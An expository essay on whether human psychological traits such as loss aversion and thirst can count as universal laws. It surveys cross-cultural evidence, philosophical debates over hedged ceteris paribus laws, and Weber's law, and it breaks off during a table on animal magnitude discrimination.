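# Whether any human psychological traits are universal laws, with loss aversion and survival drives as test cases

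## What it means for a trait to be universal

A psychological universal is a way of perceiving, feeling, deciding or learning that people share whatever society they grow up in. The anthropologist Donald Brown (2004), in *Human universals, human nature & human culture*, put the number of known universals in the hundreds, among them gossip, reciprocity, facial expressions and wariness of snakes. Two well-known candidates come from quite different parts of psychology. One is loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. The other is drives, such as hunger and thirst, that push people to act until they have met a bodily need.

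Some universals look regular enough that people call them laws. A law holds for every case in its stated scope and supports claims about what would happen in new cases. Suppose most people in every country studied dislike a coin toss that pays 100 dollars on heads and costs 100 dollars on tails. That dislike is widespread, but it is a law only if it meets both conditions.

Calling a trait "universal" can mean at least five different things, and some may be true of it while others are false.

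### Five tests

The weakest claim of universality is that the average leans in the same *direction* in every population. For the coin toss, that means the average person in each country would rather decline than play, however strong or weak that preference is.

*Size* is the claim that the average tendency is equally strong in every population. A researcher could measure the strength of loss aversion by raising the prize in a gamble until the typical person agrees to play. If the typical person in one country wants a prize of 150 dollars to risk losing 100, and the typical person in another wants 250, the tendency has the same direction in both countries but differs in size.

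Moral psychology has a clear case in which people across countries rank choices in the same order but differ in how often they accept them. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected answers to three versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone sacrifices one person. In Switch, a man can divert the trolley to a track where it will kill one worker. In Loop, he can divert it to a track where one worker's body will stop it before it reaches the five. In Footbridge, he has to push a large man into its path. In all 42 countries, people endorsed the sacrifice most often in Switch, less often in Loop and least often in Footbridge, with country averages of 81, 72 and 51 per cent. Acceptance rates varied considerably between countries. Americans accepted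 sacrifice far more readily than Chinese or Japanese participants, and acceptance rose with "relational mobility", the ease with which people in a country form new relationships (the correlations ranged from 0.56 to 0.67).

The size of an effect can be consistent across countries for one comparison but not for a closely related one. As country sample size increased, the gap between Switch and Loop converged on about 0.10 on a standard scale for differences between proportions, so it may be much the same everywhere. The gap between Loop and Footbridge was about twice as large and varied more among the countries with the largest samples.

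The 42-out-of-42 result may partly reflect who took part. The participants were visitors to a popular website, and Awad and colleagues estimate that a third of them were young, college-educated men. Drawing similar people from every country tends to make the countries look alike. An earlier project that they cite, with far fewer people per country, found a statistically reliable preference for Switch over Loop in only 11 of 19 countries, and in two the difference ran slightly the other way. Those two had samples of only around 39 people per scenario, so chance could easily have reversed the difference even if the preference is real.

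Finding a common direction across cultures also doesn't explain it. Awad and colleagues take the shared ordering as a reason to look for basic cognitive processes behind it. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) objects that they made this step without supporting evidence. The objection seems right, because cultures can agree for more than one reason.

The third test concerns mathematical *form*. A trait passes if the same equation or structure describes it in every population, even if the constants differ. For example, reluctance to take the coin toss might grow with the stake along a curve that has the same shape everywhere but is steeper in some countries than in others. The trait would then have the same form in every country but not the same size. The reverse is also possible, since two countries could be equally reluctant at a stake of 100 dollars but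 not at 10,000.

Personality researchers disagree about whether the Five-Factor Model, or Big Five, is universal. According to the model, people's traits vary together along five dimensions: neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. This is a claim about how traits correlate, so it could hold even if people in one country were far more extraverted than people in the next. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, writing in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (2024), reports that two dimensions best describe personality among the Tsimane, who forage and farm in the Bolivian Amazon, and that neither resembles any of the five. He adds that the model fits best in the urban centres of the United States.

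Allik, Realo and McCrae (2023), in *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship*, argue that people with no experience of questionnaires may answer too erratically to reveal the five-factor structure of personality, even if it exists among them. The five factors came out weakly in several African countries, but the American pattern reappeared when researchers pooled the data from five of them. McCrae is one of the model's main defenders, so one would expect him to look for such an explanation. Still, he and his colleagues leave the question open for preliterate societies until observers familiar with such questionnaires have rated the people in them.

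A much harder test is whether every individual shows the trait. A trait that only most people show fails this test. If 60 per cent of the people in each of 100 countries refuse the coin toss, the direction holds in every country, but 40 per cent of the people are exceptions. Brown makes the same distinction. He wrote that all societies have music and dance but not every person in them dances or makes music, whereas everyone past infancy gestures and uses elementary logical ideas such as "not" and "or". Some traits hold for everyone of a certain age and for nobody else, such as the ease with which children pick up a language. Allik and colleagues also separate universality across cultures from universality across persons, and they note that a structure can fit a group well while a small minority in it has a quite different arrangement of traits.

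The last test is whether people still show the trait in different *situations*, such as when the stakes are higher, the choice is worded differently, or they are tired or in company. This is the hardest of the five tests to apply, because people's behavior can change while their underlying disposition stays the same. Allik and colleagues give the example of a questionnaire item, "I often go to large parties". Fewer people would have agreed with it during the COVID-19 pandemic, but that would not mean they had become less extraverted. They compare this to a feather falling more slowly than a tennis ball because of air resistance, which does not lead physicists to propose a separate law of gravity for feathers.

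It is a fair comparison as far as it goes. But physicists can remove the air and watch the feather drop. A psychologist who says that a disposition was there all along, and that something interfered with it, owes an account of what interfered and how to measure it. Without one, no change in behaviour could ever count against the trait. (Whether a law may have exceptions at all is a question philosophers of science have fought over for decades.)

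These tests are largely independent. A tendency might have the same average in every country while a quarter of the people in each lack it, or it might have a constant form in the laboratory and disappear in the market. But a trait that has the same nonzero size everywhere must also have the same direction, and a trait that every individual shows will show up in every average.

If most people in every country studied dislike the coin toss, then the direction of the effect is the same across those countries, at least under the conditions the researchers set up. Its size, its form and the situations in which it appears could still vary. Some people in those countries don't share the dislike, so the finding might support a law about national averages but cannot support one about individuals.

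A trait found "in every country studied" may still not be universal, because psychologists recruit most of their participants from populations that are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD). Henrich, who helped to coin the term in 2010, warns against treating all other populations as a single contrasting type, because they also differ widely from one another.

### Norenzayan and Heine's hierarchy

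The five tests suit a tendency that researchers can measure and average. Psychologists also ask the more basic question of whether people in different societies have the same mental capacities. In *Psychological Universals* (2005), the cultural psychologists Ara Norenzayan and Steven Heine set out a hierarchy for answering it. To classify a capacity, a researcher asks up to three questions in order and stops at the first "no".

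| Kind | Present in all societies? | Used for the same purpose? | Used to the same degree? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonuniversal | No | | | Calculating on an imagined abacus |
| Existential universal | Yes | No | | Persisting in response to success or failure |
| Functional universal | Yes | Yes | No | Paying to punish unfair behaviour |
| Accessibility universal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Social facilitation (a candidate) |

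People who train for years on an abacus come to do arithmetic by imagining its beads moving. However useful this method is, it is a nonuniversal because people who have never encountered an abacus don't use it.

An existential universal is a trait that exists everywhere but serves different purposes in different places. Heine and colleagues reported in 2001 that North American students persisted longer at a task after succeeding at it, while Japanese students persisted longer after failing. Both groups can register success and failure and adjust their effort, but they respond to the feedback differently. A functional universal serves the same purpose everywhere but is used more readily in some places. Henrich and colleagues ran economic games in 15 societies and reported in 2006 that some people in every society would give up money to punish an unfair player. The number of people willing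 to do this, and the amount they would give up, varied widely.

An accessibility universal, the strongest kind, is present in every society, for the same purpose and to the same degree. One plausible candidate is social facilitation, in which the presence of others improves performance on easy tasks and worsens it on hard ones. Robert Zajonc and colleagues found the pattern in cockroaches in 1969, so human culture can hardly be its only source. However, Norenzayan and Heine knew of no systematic attempt to demonstrate an accessibility universal.

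A researcher can show that a capacity differs between two societies by finding one convincing difference. Showing that it is equally accessible everywhere is harder, because the researcher has to establish that there are no differences across many societies, using a measure that means the same thing in each. A small study that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one.

The hierarchy overlaps with the five tests but doesn't replace them. Accessibility is close to the test of whether an effect is the same size across societies, while a functional universal often has the same direction but varies in size. Neither category shows whether every individual has the capacity, because both describe societies.

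### Universal behaviours and universal capacities

Anthropologists start with what people can be seen to do. Brown calls a trait an absolute universal if it occurs among all peoples known to ethnography and history, and a near universal if there are a few known or suspected exceptions. Making fire is a near universal because there are good reports of a very few peoples who used fire but could not make it. A statistical universal only has to occur in unrelated societies more often than chance would suggest, so it may be far from universal in the ordinary sense. For instance, in a surprising number of unrelated languages, the word for the pupil of the eye refers to a little person, presumably because people see their own reflection there.

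The phrase "known to ethnography" is an important limit on the first of these definitions, because nobody has examined all societies. Brown admits that most of the sampling has not been rigorous. In his 2025 entry on cultural universals in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the anthropologist Manvir Singh describes two standard lists that researchers use, one of 186 societies and another of 60. Both leave out much of human diversity, and the societies on them are not fully independent, so two matching cases may be one case counted twice.

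One good counterexample is therefore enough to show that a trait is not an absolute universal. Singh's earlier work had supported the view that dance and lullabies were universal. Then Kim Hill, an anthropologist who had spent more than 120 months between 1977 and 2020 living among the Northern Aché of Paraguay, told him that he had never seen them dance or heard them sing to an infant. The two published the finding together in 2025. UC Davis' *Study suggests dance and lullabies aren't universal human behaviors* (2025) reports that Aché adults sang alone, except for the church singing that missionaries had brought. Men sang mainly about hunting and women mainly about dead relatives. Parents calmed fussy babies with playful speech, funny faces and giggling.

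The Northern Aché seem to have once had dance and lullabies and then lost them. ASU News' *New research suggests lullabies and dancing are not universal* (2025) includes a photograph of the neighbouring Southern Aché dancing. Nautilus' *This plaintive song is from a land without lullabies* reports that genetic analysis suggests the Northern Aché may be related to settled farming peoples whose other descendants have both dance and lullabies. The Northern Aché also lost horticulture, shamanism and the ability to make fire, and kept their fires going by carrying burning sticks and blowing on the embers. Singh and Hill think the most likely cause is a series of population collapses that left too few people to pass things on. They allow that dance and lullabies may have been lost later, when the Aché moved onto reservations.

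Singh now considers lullabies a near-universal behaviour, but says the psychological mechanisms for producing and responding to them still "seem universal". He does not think the finding rules out an evolved adaptation for dance or for responding to lullabies, but he thinks cultural transmission does more to sustain such practices than he and others had supposed. On this view, lullabies are more like fire-making, which somebody has to invent and teach, than like smiling.

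The claim about behaviour rests on decades of direct observation, but the claim about capacity is an inference. Hill recorded what Aché parents did. He did not test how Aché infants respond to a lullaby, and Singh says only that the parents "would presumably find them useful". The inference is reasonable, given how recently the practice seems to have disappeared and how common it is elsewhere. But anyone who defends a universal by shifting the claim from behaviour to capacity needs to show that the capacity exists, since it is hard to tell whether people have a capacity they never use.

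The opposite inference, from a behaviour found everywhere to an inborn capacity for it, is no safer. Social norms exist in every society, and some psychologists conclude that humans inherit mental machinery specifically for them. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023) argues that societies might instead arrive at roughly similar norms because they face similar problems of cooperation and tackle them with the same general-purpose intelligence. This would be hard to believe if every society had exactly the same norms, but their norms differ. Norms might also have spread because societies borrowed them from one another, just as domestic dogs live nearly everywhere because people spread them.

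### The problem of abstraction

How widely a trait holds also depends on how one describes it. Norenzayan and Heine illustrate this with self-enhancement, the tendency to see oneself too favourably. When it is described as something like boasting, such as rating oneself above one's peers, the average effect among Westerners is d = .86, meaning that their self-ratings are nearly nine-tenths of a standard deviation above an unbiased rating. Among East Asians the average is about zero, so self-enhancement described this way is not universal even in direction.

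The same motive can also be described as wanting to be a good person by the standards of one's own society. A person meets those standards by standing out where people admire confidence, but self-criticism may work better where they admire modesty and effort. Under this description, self-enhancement may well be universal, and the East Asian results are no longer an exception.

The two descriptions are of the same people, but the narrow one rules out more. It predicts that a student in Osaka will rate herself above average, and it is often wrong. The broad version makes no prediction about her rating until the local standards are specified, and it is hard to imagine what she could do that would contradict it. Awad and colleagues mention a similar case. Every culture forbids some form of homicide, but cultures disagree about which killings are wrong, so the universal prohibition leaves most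 of the interesting questions unanswered.

One solution is to include the variation in the claim itself. Brown does this with conditional universals, in which the universal part is an if-then rule. He compares them to calluses, which not everyone has but which form wherever a hand suffers steady friction. Jealousy may work this way. Its severity differs considerably between societies, and Singh's entry traces part of the difference to how much parents invest in their children and how certain fathers are of paternity. A rule connecting jealousy to those conditions would allow for variation and could still turn out to be false. A related idea in biology is the reaction norm, the range of traits that one set of genes produces in different environments.

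The claim that everyone refuses even bets can be stretched in the same way. It is false if even one person accepts such a bet. It could be weakened to "everyone cares about what they might lose", which is probably true, but no choice over a coin toss could refute that. A candidate law has to fall between these two claims. It must specify a measurable quantity and state in advance when that quantity should change.

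## Whether psychology can have laws at all

Thirsty people usually drink, but not if they are fasting or think the water is poisoned. Generalisations about behaviour nearly always have exceptions like these, and most philosophers of science accept that psychology has no strict laws, meaning laws without exceptions. They disagree about whether this means psychology has no laws at all, has laws that allow exceptions, or does not need laws.

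Part of the disagreement is over how much to demand of a law. In *There are no Laws of the Social Sciences* (2004), the philosopher John Roberts considers the statement that all seawater is salty. It is true, and it supports claims about new cases, since a glass filled from the Atlantic tomorrow would taste salty too. Roberts still denies that it is a law, because the sea is salty as a result of conditions on the early Earth and could have been fresh without breaking any law of nature. For him, a law must hold in all physically possible circumstances, which is a much stricter requirement than reliable prediction.

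### Davidson's argument from rationality

Donald Davidson, in *Mental Events* (1970), started from three principles that seem to contradict one another:

1. Mental and physical events cause one another. When a man sees a ship approaching, the ship causes him to believe that it is approaching.
2. Wherever one event causes another, a strict deterministic law covers the two.
3. No strict law lets anyone predict or explain mental events.

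The first two principles imply that a strict law covers the ship and the belief, which the third seems to rule out. Davidson resolved this by arguing that the man's belief is also a physical event in his brain. A strict law of physics covers that event under its physical description, but the law contains no terms for beliefs.

Davidson's main support for the third principle is how people work out what others believe and want. An interpreter has to look for a theory of the other person "that finds him consistent, a believer of truths", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* quotes Davidson. Suppose a woman leaves her umbrella at home on a rainy morning. She may think the rain has stopped, or she may like getting wet, and something she says at lunch could change which explanation makes the best sense of her. The evidence is never complete, so the interpretation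 stays open to revision. Physicists apply no such standard of rationality when they measure a stone's mass. Davidson concluded that no strict law could connect beliefs with physical states, because people attribute the two by different standards.

Henry Jackman, in *Belief, Rationality, and Psychophysical Laws*, replies that the "ideal of rationality" can mean very different things. He thinks Davidson's argument is plausible only because it blurs two of these meanings, and that no consistent reading of the term supports it.

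Even if the argument works, it applies only to states that an observer attributes by making sense of the whole person. A researcher who measures the smallest difference in weight that someone can feel (the subject of Weber's law) doesn't have to find that person consistent or truthful. Thirst is probably more like this sensitivity to weight than like the umbrella example.

Davidson's second argument is broader. He held that only physics is a closed system, in which scientists can make a generalisation precise without borrowing terms from another science. A psychologist who wants to remove the exceptions to a claim about memory has to use non-psychological terms such as "stroke" and "drug". That seems right, but it is equally true of biology and geology, and it rules out only strict laws.

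### Fodor's hedged laws

Jerry Fodor agreed that psychological generalisations have exceptions, but he defended them as hedged laws, which hold *ceteris paribus*, or "other things being equal". For example, a person who wants something and believes that a certain act is the best way to get it will attempt that act. People rely on this generalisation to predict one another, and Fodor insisted that it is neither false nor uninformative.

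The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) explains how Fodor thought a psychological law could be true despite having exceptions. Psychologists can't list all the exceptions in psychological terms, but a neurologist or a biochemist might be able to explain each one. One example is the hedged law that thirsty people drink, other things being equal. Each time a person is thirsty, the thirst consists in some physical state of the brain and body. Fodor called a further condition a "completer" if it and that state together guarantee drinking, but neither does alone. On the simplest proposal, the hedged law is true if every physical form of thirst has a completer.

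Stephen Schiffer objected that a mental state can take many very different physical forms, so they are unlikely to all have completers. Fodor then relaxed the rule so that a physical form of thirst without a completer for one law would not refute that law, provided it had completers for many other laws about thirst.

This counted too many laws as true, as Peter Mott showed with the supposed law that thirsty people eat salt, other things being equal. Perhaps no form of thirst has a completer that leads to eating salt. But thirst has completers for many other laws, so the salt law counts as true. One can block the example by requiring that enough forms of thirst have completers for the law in question, but that leaves open how many are enough.

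### False or empty

Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, think that no repair of this sort will succeed. They discuss a dilemma that the philosopher of science Marc Lange formulated in 1993. Economists say that when demand for a product rises and supply stays the same, its price goes up. That claim is false as stated, because sellers may not know that demand has risen, or a natural disaster may disrupt the market. Nobody can list everything that might interfere. But if an economist adds "unless something interferes", the claim may end up meaning only that the price will go up unless it doesn't, which is empty because it is true whatever happens.

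Roberts later built the dilemma into a short argument about the social sciences:

1. If there are any social laws, they are hedged.
2. There are no hedged laws.
3. Therefore, there are no social laws.

Roberts argues for the first premise on the grounds that an enormous variety of physical arrangements can make up a social system. Many kinds of object can serve as money, for example, and far more arrangements of people and things can make up a market. Some of these arrangements will develop in ways that no economist would predict. Roberts imagines a currency market on a planet that a comet will hit within hours, and a population whose brain molecules happen to be arranged so that everyone will soon become an ascetic. Because such cases are possible, even if they never occur, an economic regularity that held without exception would still be as fragile as the saltiness of the sea.

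Roberts was writing about markets and social classes, but his argument also applies to psychology if mental states can take many physical forms too. The comet is the weaker of his two examples in psychology, because a psychologist can limit a claim about thirst to living people, and a comet that kills everyone would then create no exceptions. His example of people suddenly becoming ascetics is harder to answer. A similar change could happen inside a thirsty person's brain, and no purely psychological description would rule it out beforehand.

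For the second premise, Roberts goes through what "interference" might mean. Applied to the claim that thirsty people drink unless something interferes, his options look like this:

| What counts as interference | What the claim becomes |
|---|---|
| Any case in which a thirsty person doesn't drink | A tautology |
| Something that nobody can identify, even roughly | No definite claim |
| Anything that explains why the person didn't drink | A claim so weak that almost any generalisation would pass |
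| Anything in a class that researchers can specify independently | A strict law in abbreviated form |
| Something that researchers can recognise but not define | Possibly a genuine hedged law |

Lange, who offers the last option, thinks a physicist can understand what sort of thing would interfere with a law without being able to list every case, just as people understand plenty of words that they can't define. For example, a metal bar expands in proportion to the rise in temperature, unless someone is hammering on its ends. Roberts argues that social scientists have no such understanding, because the possible disturbances include complex physical states that they have no way of describing. He doesn't try to refute Lange's view for physics.

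Psychologists seem to be somewhere in between. Someone who studies thirst can say in advance that nausea or a locked door might stop a person from drinking, but not which rare brain states would. Lange answers that scientists need to consider only disturbances that are common enough and large enough to matter for their purposes. He contrasts them with a runner who says she can run a four-minute mile and then adds an exception after each failure, such as "not on this track" or "not on sunny Tuesdays in March". Unlike the runner, a psychologist who names nausea before the experiment has committed herself to a claim, even if her list of exceptions is incomplete.

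Roberts doesn't conclude that social science is unscientific. He describes Jeffrey Paige's research on farming societies, which found that commercial haciendas tended to lead to revolt and plantations to labour reforms. These are statistical findings about the societies Paige studied, and it may be reasonable to expect similar patterns elsewhere. Roberts sees no benefit in first turning the findings into a hedged law and then deriving predictions from it.

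### Hedged laws in physics

Martin Carrier argued in *In defense of psychological laws* (1998) that physicists use hedged laws too, so if physics has laws, hedging can't be a reason to deny that psychology has them as well. The metal bar is one example of a hedged law in physics. Another is the rule that planets move in ellipses, other things being equal. Peter Lipton points out in *All Else Being Equal* (1999) that no planet moves in an exact ellipse, because other planets pull on it.

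Earman and Roberts accept that much of physics is like this, but say that fundamental physics is not. Einstein's law of gravitation relates the curvature of spacetime to matter and energy, and it has no "unless" clause. Newton's second law doesn't have one either, because it refers to the total force on a body, whatever the source. An astronomer who wrongly assumes that gravity is the only force acting on a planet has misapplied the law, not found an exception to it. Earman and Roberts claim only that such laws would have no exceptions if they were true, not that they are true.

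Carrier's comparison puts psychology in the same position as the study of heated metal bars, but physicists, unlike psychologists, usually know how to combine the causes at work. John Stuart Mill thought that laws have no real exceptions, and that apparent exceptions come from several laws acting at once. A balloon doesn't violate the law that heavy bodies tend to fall, because the air is pushing it up at the same time. One could likewise say that thirst always pushes people towards drinking, but that a stronger motive pushes the other way in someone who is fasting.

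Treating two competing motives like physical forces helps only if there is a rule for combining them. Physicists can add the forces on a body and calculate where it will go. Without such a rule for motives, a psychologist finds out which one was stronger by watching what the person does, so the explanation fits any outcome.

### Exceptions with independent explanations

In 1995 Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed a way to give a hedge some content. They compared it to a cheque, because anyone who asserts a hedged law promises that each exception has an explanation supported by independent evidence. If a thirsty man leaves a glass of water untouched, the psychologist has to identify what interfered, such as a fast, and have evidence for it besides the untouched glass.

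The runner with her growing list of excuses would probably fail this requirement, but it doesn't exclude enough. Earman and Roberts apply it to the claim that all spherical bodies conduct electricity, other things being equal. A rubber ball doesn't conduct, but its molecular structure explains why, and there is independent evidence of that structure. The same goes for every other exception, so the claim passes, although being spherical has nothing to do with conducting electricity. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz showed that "if a person looks to the right, she will see a kangaroo" passes too, because there is an explanation for each case in which she doesn't see one.

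A randomised experiment can provide evidence that one thing makes a difference to another. A researcher could randomly divide volunteers into two groups, keep water from one group for several hours, and then measure how much everyone drinks. Because chance decided who went without, the groups should differ only randomly in everything else, including factors that nobody has thought of. The researcher can therefore test whether going without water increases drinking even before she can list every exception. A similar experiment on whether looking right rather than left makes people see more kangaroos would show no effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, however, such an experiment strongly confirms a claim only for the population that the volunteers came from.

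Schurz proposes reading "other things being equal" as "normally". He argues that "birds normally can fly" implies that most birds can fly, which is easy to test. He also gives a reason to expect such generalisations in the life sciences. An organism has to keep itself within certain limits to stay alive, so the mechanisms that do this must work most of the time, or its ancestors would not have survived. Ruth Millikan and others object that a trait need not usually do what it evolved to do. Nearly all sperm cells, for example, fail to fertilise an egg. Schurz's reasoning is more convincing for bodily needs, where repeated failure is fatal, than for a preference about coin tosses. In either case it supports a claim about most people, not every person.

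### Woodward's stable relations

James Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, argues that scientists can explain things without laws, contrary to what much of this dispute assumes. He thinks they need *invariant* relations, which continue to hold when someone intervenes on them.

He defines an intervention to test whether X affects Y as a change to X that could affect Y only through X and that isn't correlated with Y's other causes. A drug trial breaks the first condition if patients feel better because they know they are getting the drug. It breaks the second if the treated patients were healthier to begin with.

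A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but forcing the needle down won't cause one. The relation between the reading and the storm doesn't hold when someone intervenes on the reading, so the reading doesn't explain the storm. By contrast, heating a gas in a rigid container does raise its pressure. An engineer can use the relation between temperature and pressure to work out what would happen at other temperatures, and for Woodward that is what makes the relation explanatory.

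Invariance comes in degrees. Woodward uses an example from the economist Trygve Haavelmo, the relation between a car's top speed and how far the driver presses the accelerator. On a flat, dry road this relation may be very exact, and it is useful for driving. It fails on a hill, in a headwind or after a mechanic has adjusted the engine. The engineering principles that explain how the engine works hold in all these conditions, so someone who knows them can answer more questions about what would happen if things were different. But the accelerator relation still explains something, unlike the barometer reading.

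Woodward and his colleague Christopher Hitchcock think a relation can explain even if it is nothing like a law of nature. Hitchcock and Woodward give a formula for the height of a plant:

Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U

Here Y is the height, X₁ is the amount of water, X₂ is the amount of fertiliser and U stands for unknown sources of error. The constants a₁ and a₂ give the extra height from each additional unit of water and fertiliser, respectively. The formula is explanatory if changing the water and fertiliser would change the height by roughly the amount it predicts, even if it doesn't work in a flood.

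Much of psychology could meet this standard. Raising the prize in a coin toss is an intervention, and a psychologist can test over what range of prizes and stakes people's choices follow the same rule. She doesn't need to test every possible change. Woodward notes that economists want their principles of choice to hold when prices, incentives or information change, but don't worry that brain surgery could make a selfish person generous.

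Marc Lange, in *Laws, Counterfactuals, Stability, and Degrees of Lawhood* (1999), denies that laws are just the most stable regularities on such a scale. An accidental truth can survive some changes in circumstances, but he thinks a law's stability is of a different kind. This distinction matters more for the question of what a law of nature is than for a study of loss aversion, where researchers have to find out which changes the tendency survives whether or not it counts as a law.

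### Effects and capacities

Robert Cummins raises a different objection in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"* (2000). He accepts that psychologists have found well-confirmed regularities but denies that these explain anything. In his view, psychology's laws are effects, which psychologists still have to explain. In the McGurk effect, for example, people who watch a speaker's mouth hear a consonant like the one the mouth appears to be making. Saying "because of the McGurk effect" doesn't explain why a listener misheard a syllable, since the McGurk effect is just the fact that people mishear in this way. Cummins compares such answers to those of Molière's doctors, who explained that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

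He argues that people can predict something without being able to explain it, and that explaining it doesn't always improve their predictions. For centuries sailors used tables to predict the tides without knowing what caused them. Newton's theory explained the tides but didn't improve the predictions.

Cummins thinks psychologists should mainly explain capacities, such as seeing depth or learning a language. They can do this by breaking a capacity down into simpler ones and showing how these work together, much as an assembly line makes a complicated product through a series of simple tasks. Effects are then useful as clues to how a capacity works. Suppose one machine multiplies by the method children learn at school and another by repeated addition. Both give the right answers, but only the second takes about twice as long to multiply a number by 24 as by 12. Their timing therefore shows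 which method each uses.

By this reasoning, "she refused the bet because she is loss averse" may mean little more than that she is the sort of person who refuses such bets. It explains somewhat more if other evidence of her loss aversion, such as her earlier choices, predicted the refusal. Woodward would count that as a shallow explanation, like explaining a car's speed by the position of the accelerator. Cummins seems right that a deeper explanation has to describe how people evaluate gains and losses. But he goes too far in saying that regularities never explain, because knowing what a choice depends on is part of understanding it.

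In *Laws of Human Behavior* (2025), Donald Pfaff and Sandra Sherman make a much more confident case for psychological laws. They argue that many findings about behaviour and the brain are as rigorous and replicable as gravity and the second law of thermodynamics. Pfaff is a neurobiologist at Rockefeller University, and Sherman is a former government lawyer and professor of English. Their evidence comes from conditioning, habit formation, social behaviour and the measurement of sensation. They present it partly as an answer to the worry that many psychological findings don't replicate.

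Replication is good evidence that a regularity exists, but it doesn't make the regularity a law in Roberts's sense. Anyone can confirm repeatedly and very precisely that seawater is salty, and that isn't a law. Replication also doesn't explain an effect. Pfaff and Sherman partly answer Cummins's objection, because each chapter adds neurobiological results to the behavioural ones. But they use these results to support the law, whereas Cummins would want them to show how the behaviour comes about.

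Trafimow and Fiedler (2024), in *An exploration of physics envy with implications for desiderata of psychology theories*, start from the opposite view, that psychology's theories are less anchored in fundamental laws than those of physics. They consider several possible reasons and favour the explanation that physicists reason about idealised universes and deliberately leave out relevant factors. They admit that the evidence is scarce, mainly a few telling examples. If they are right, more precise replication alone won't close the gap, because psychologists also need theories about simplified cases that never occur exactly.

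### Social psychology as history

In *Social Psychology as History* (1973), Kenneth Gergen argued that social behaviour changes too much over time to have lasting laws. One reason is that people learn about psychology. Someone who has read that bystanders often fail to help in an emergency may make a point of helping, which would make the finding less true of her. Another reason is that theories often depend on motives particular to one culture. Leon Festinger's theory of social comparison depends on people wanting to evaluate themselves accurately, and Gergen thought it easy to imagine societies in which they don't. He concluded that social psychologists mostly record the habits of their own time.

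Barry Schlenker replied in *Social Psychology and Science* (1974) that Gergen had confused particular behaviours with the abstract principles behind them. The behaviours change, but a principle can predict different behaviour in different circumstances. Having learned about a theory can be one of those circumstances.

Schlenker is right that behavior can change while the principles behind it stay the same. But his reply shows only that lasting principles are possible. Someone still has to find one and state in advance when it applies, or it will be as hard to refute as the claim that everyone cares about what they might lose. Gergen allowed that some tendencies last longer than others, especially those with a basis in physiology. On that view, thirst should be much less likely to change over history than a preference about gambles. Researchers can also treat publishing a finding as an intervention.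 If people still refuse the same bets after reading about loss aversion, the tendency is more stable than if they change their minds.

### A working standard

Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002) suggest that when scientists write "ceteris paribus", the phrase points to some more respectable claim. A psychologist can avoid much of the dispute by stating that claim directly, in three parts.

The *scope* is the set of people and situations the claim covers. The *form* is how the variables depend on each other, written as an equation if possible. The *known exceptions* are the conditions under which the researcher expects the claim to fail, described so that others can recognise them before seeing how people behave. For example, "Thirsty people drink, other things being equal" might become "healthy adults who have gone without water for a day will drink within ten minutes if safe water is in reach,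 unless they are fasting or nauseous". This version may well be false, but an experiment could show that it is.

In *Ceteris Paribus-Laws*, Robert Kowalenko proposes a way to find these conditions. Researchers often analyse their data with a regression model, which estimates how much each factor contributes while the others stay fixed. Kowalenko argues that a hedged generalisation qualifies as a law if conditions taken from that model can replace the hedge, and he illustrates this with three studies in human biology. The method is limited because a model can't include a factor that nobody measured.

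New exceptions will therefore turn up, and a researcher may add them to the list. But the data that revealed an exception can't also confirm the revised claim. If thirsty volunteers refuse to drink because the water is warm, she can add "unless the water is warm" to her claim, but she then has to test the revised claim on different people.

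## Regularities of perception, learning and movement

A few findings in psychology are stated as equations, so researchers can check exactly where they fail. Most of them concern simple tasks, such as telling two weights apart or reaching for a target. By contrast, the last law on Pfaff and Sherman's list, "Humans Behave Altruistically", has no equation and would be much harder to refute.

### Weber's law

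A person holding a 100-gram weight can typically notice an increase of about 2 grams. If the weight is 1,000 grams, the increase has to be about 20 grams. Weber's law, which takes its name from the nineteenth-century physiologist Ernst Weber, describes this pattern:

ΔI / I = k

Here I is the intensity of the stimulus, ΔI is the smallest change a person can notice, and k is a constant called the Weber fraction. *Is Information in the Brain Represented in Continuous or Discrete Form?* (2018) gives a fraction of 0.02 for lifted weights. Brightness, loudness and the taste of salt have their own fractions. Researchers present many pairs of weights and define the smallest noticeable change as the difference at which people pick the heavier one on a set proportion of trials, such as 75 per cent.

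The law breaks down for very weak stimuli. It implies that people could tell 0.01 grams from 0.0102 grams, although they probably couldn't feel either. *Weber's Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition* explains that Gustav Fechner, who built on Weber's work, proposed a more general version with an added constant, ΔI = kI + c. The table uses 0.02 for k and an invented value of 0.5 grams for c.

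| Starting weight | Noticeable change under Weber's law | Noticeable change with the constant | Change as a share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 g | 20 g | 20.5 g | 2.05% |
| 100 g | 2 g | 2.5 g | 2.5% |
| 10 g | 0.2 g | 0.7 g | 7% |
| 1 g | 0.02 g | 0.52 g | 52% |

The constant hardly matters for a heavy weight, but for a light one it matters more than the fraction does. When people judge whether a tone is short or long, the fraction can change at both the short and long ends of the range, according to *Measuring quantities using oscillators and pulse generators*.

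In 2025 a meta-analysis tested how well the law describes other animals. Worsley, Schroeder and Dixit (2025), in *How animals discriminate between stimulus magnitudes*, used a formula that includes Weber's law as a special case:

perceived difference = ΔI / Iⁿ

If n is 1, Weber's law holds. If n is 0, only the absolute difference matters. Suppose an animal can just detect a 2-gram difference at 100 grams. The exponent then determines what it can detect at 1,000 grams:

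| Exponent n | Noticeable difference at 1,000 g | Name |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 g | No effect of magnitude |
| 0.5 | 6.3 g | Near miss to Weber's law |
| 1 | 20 g | Weber's law |
| 1.5 | 63 g | Opposite miss |

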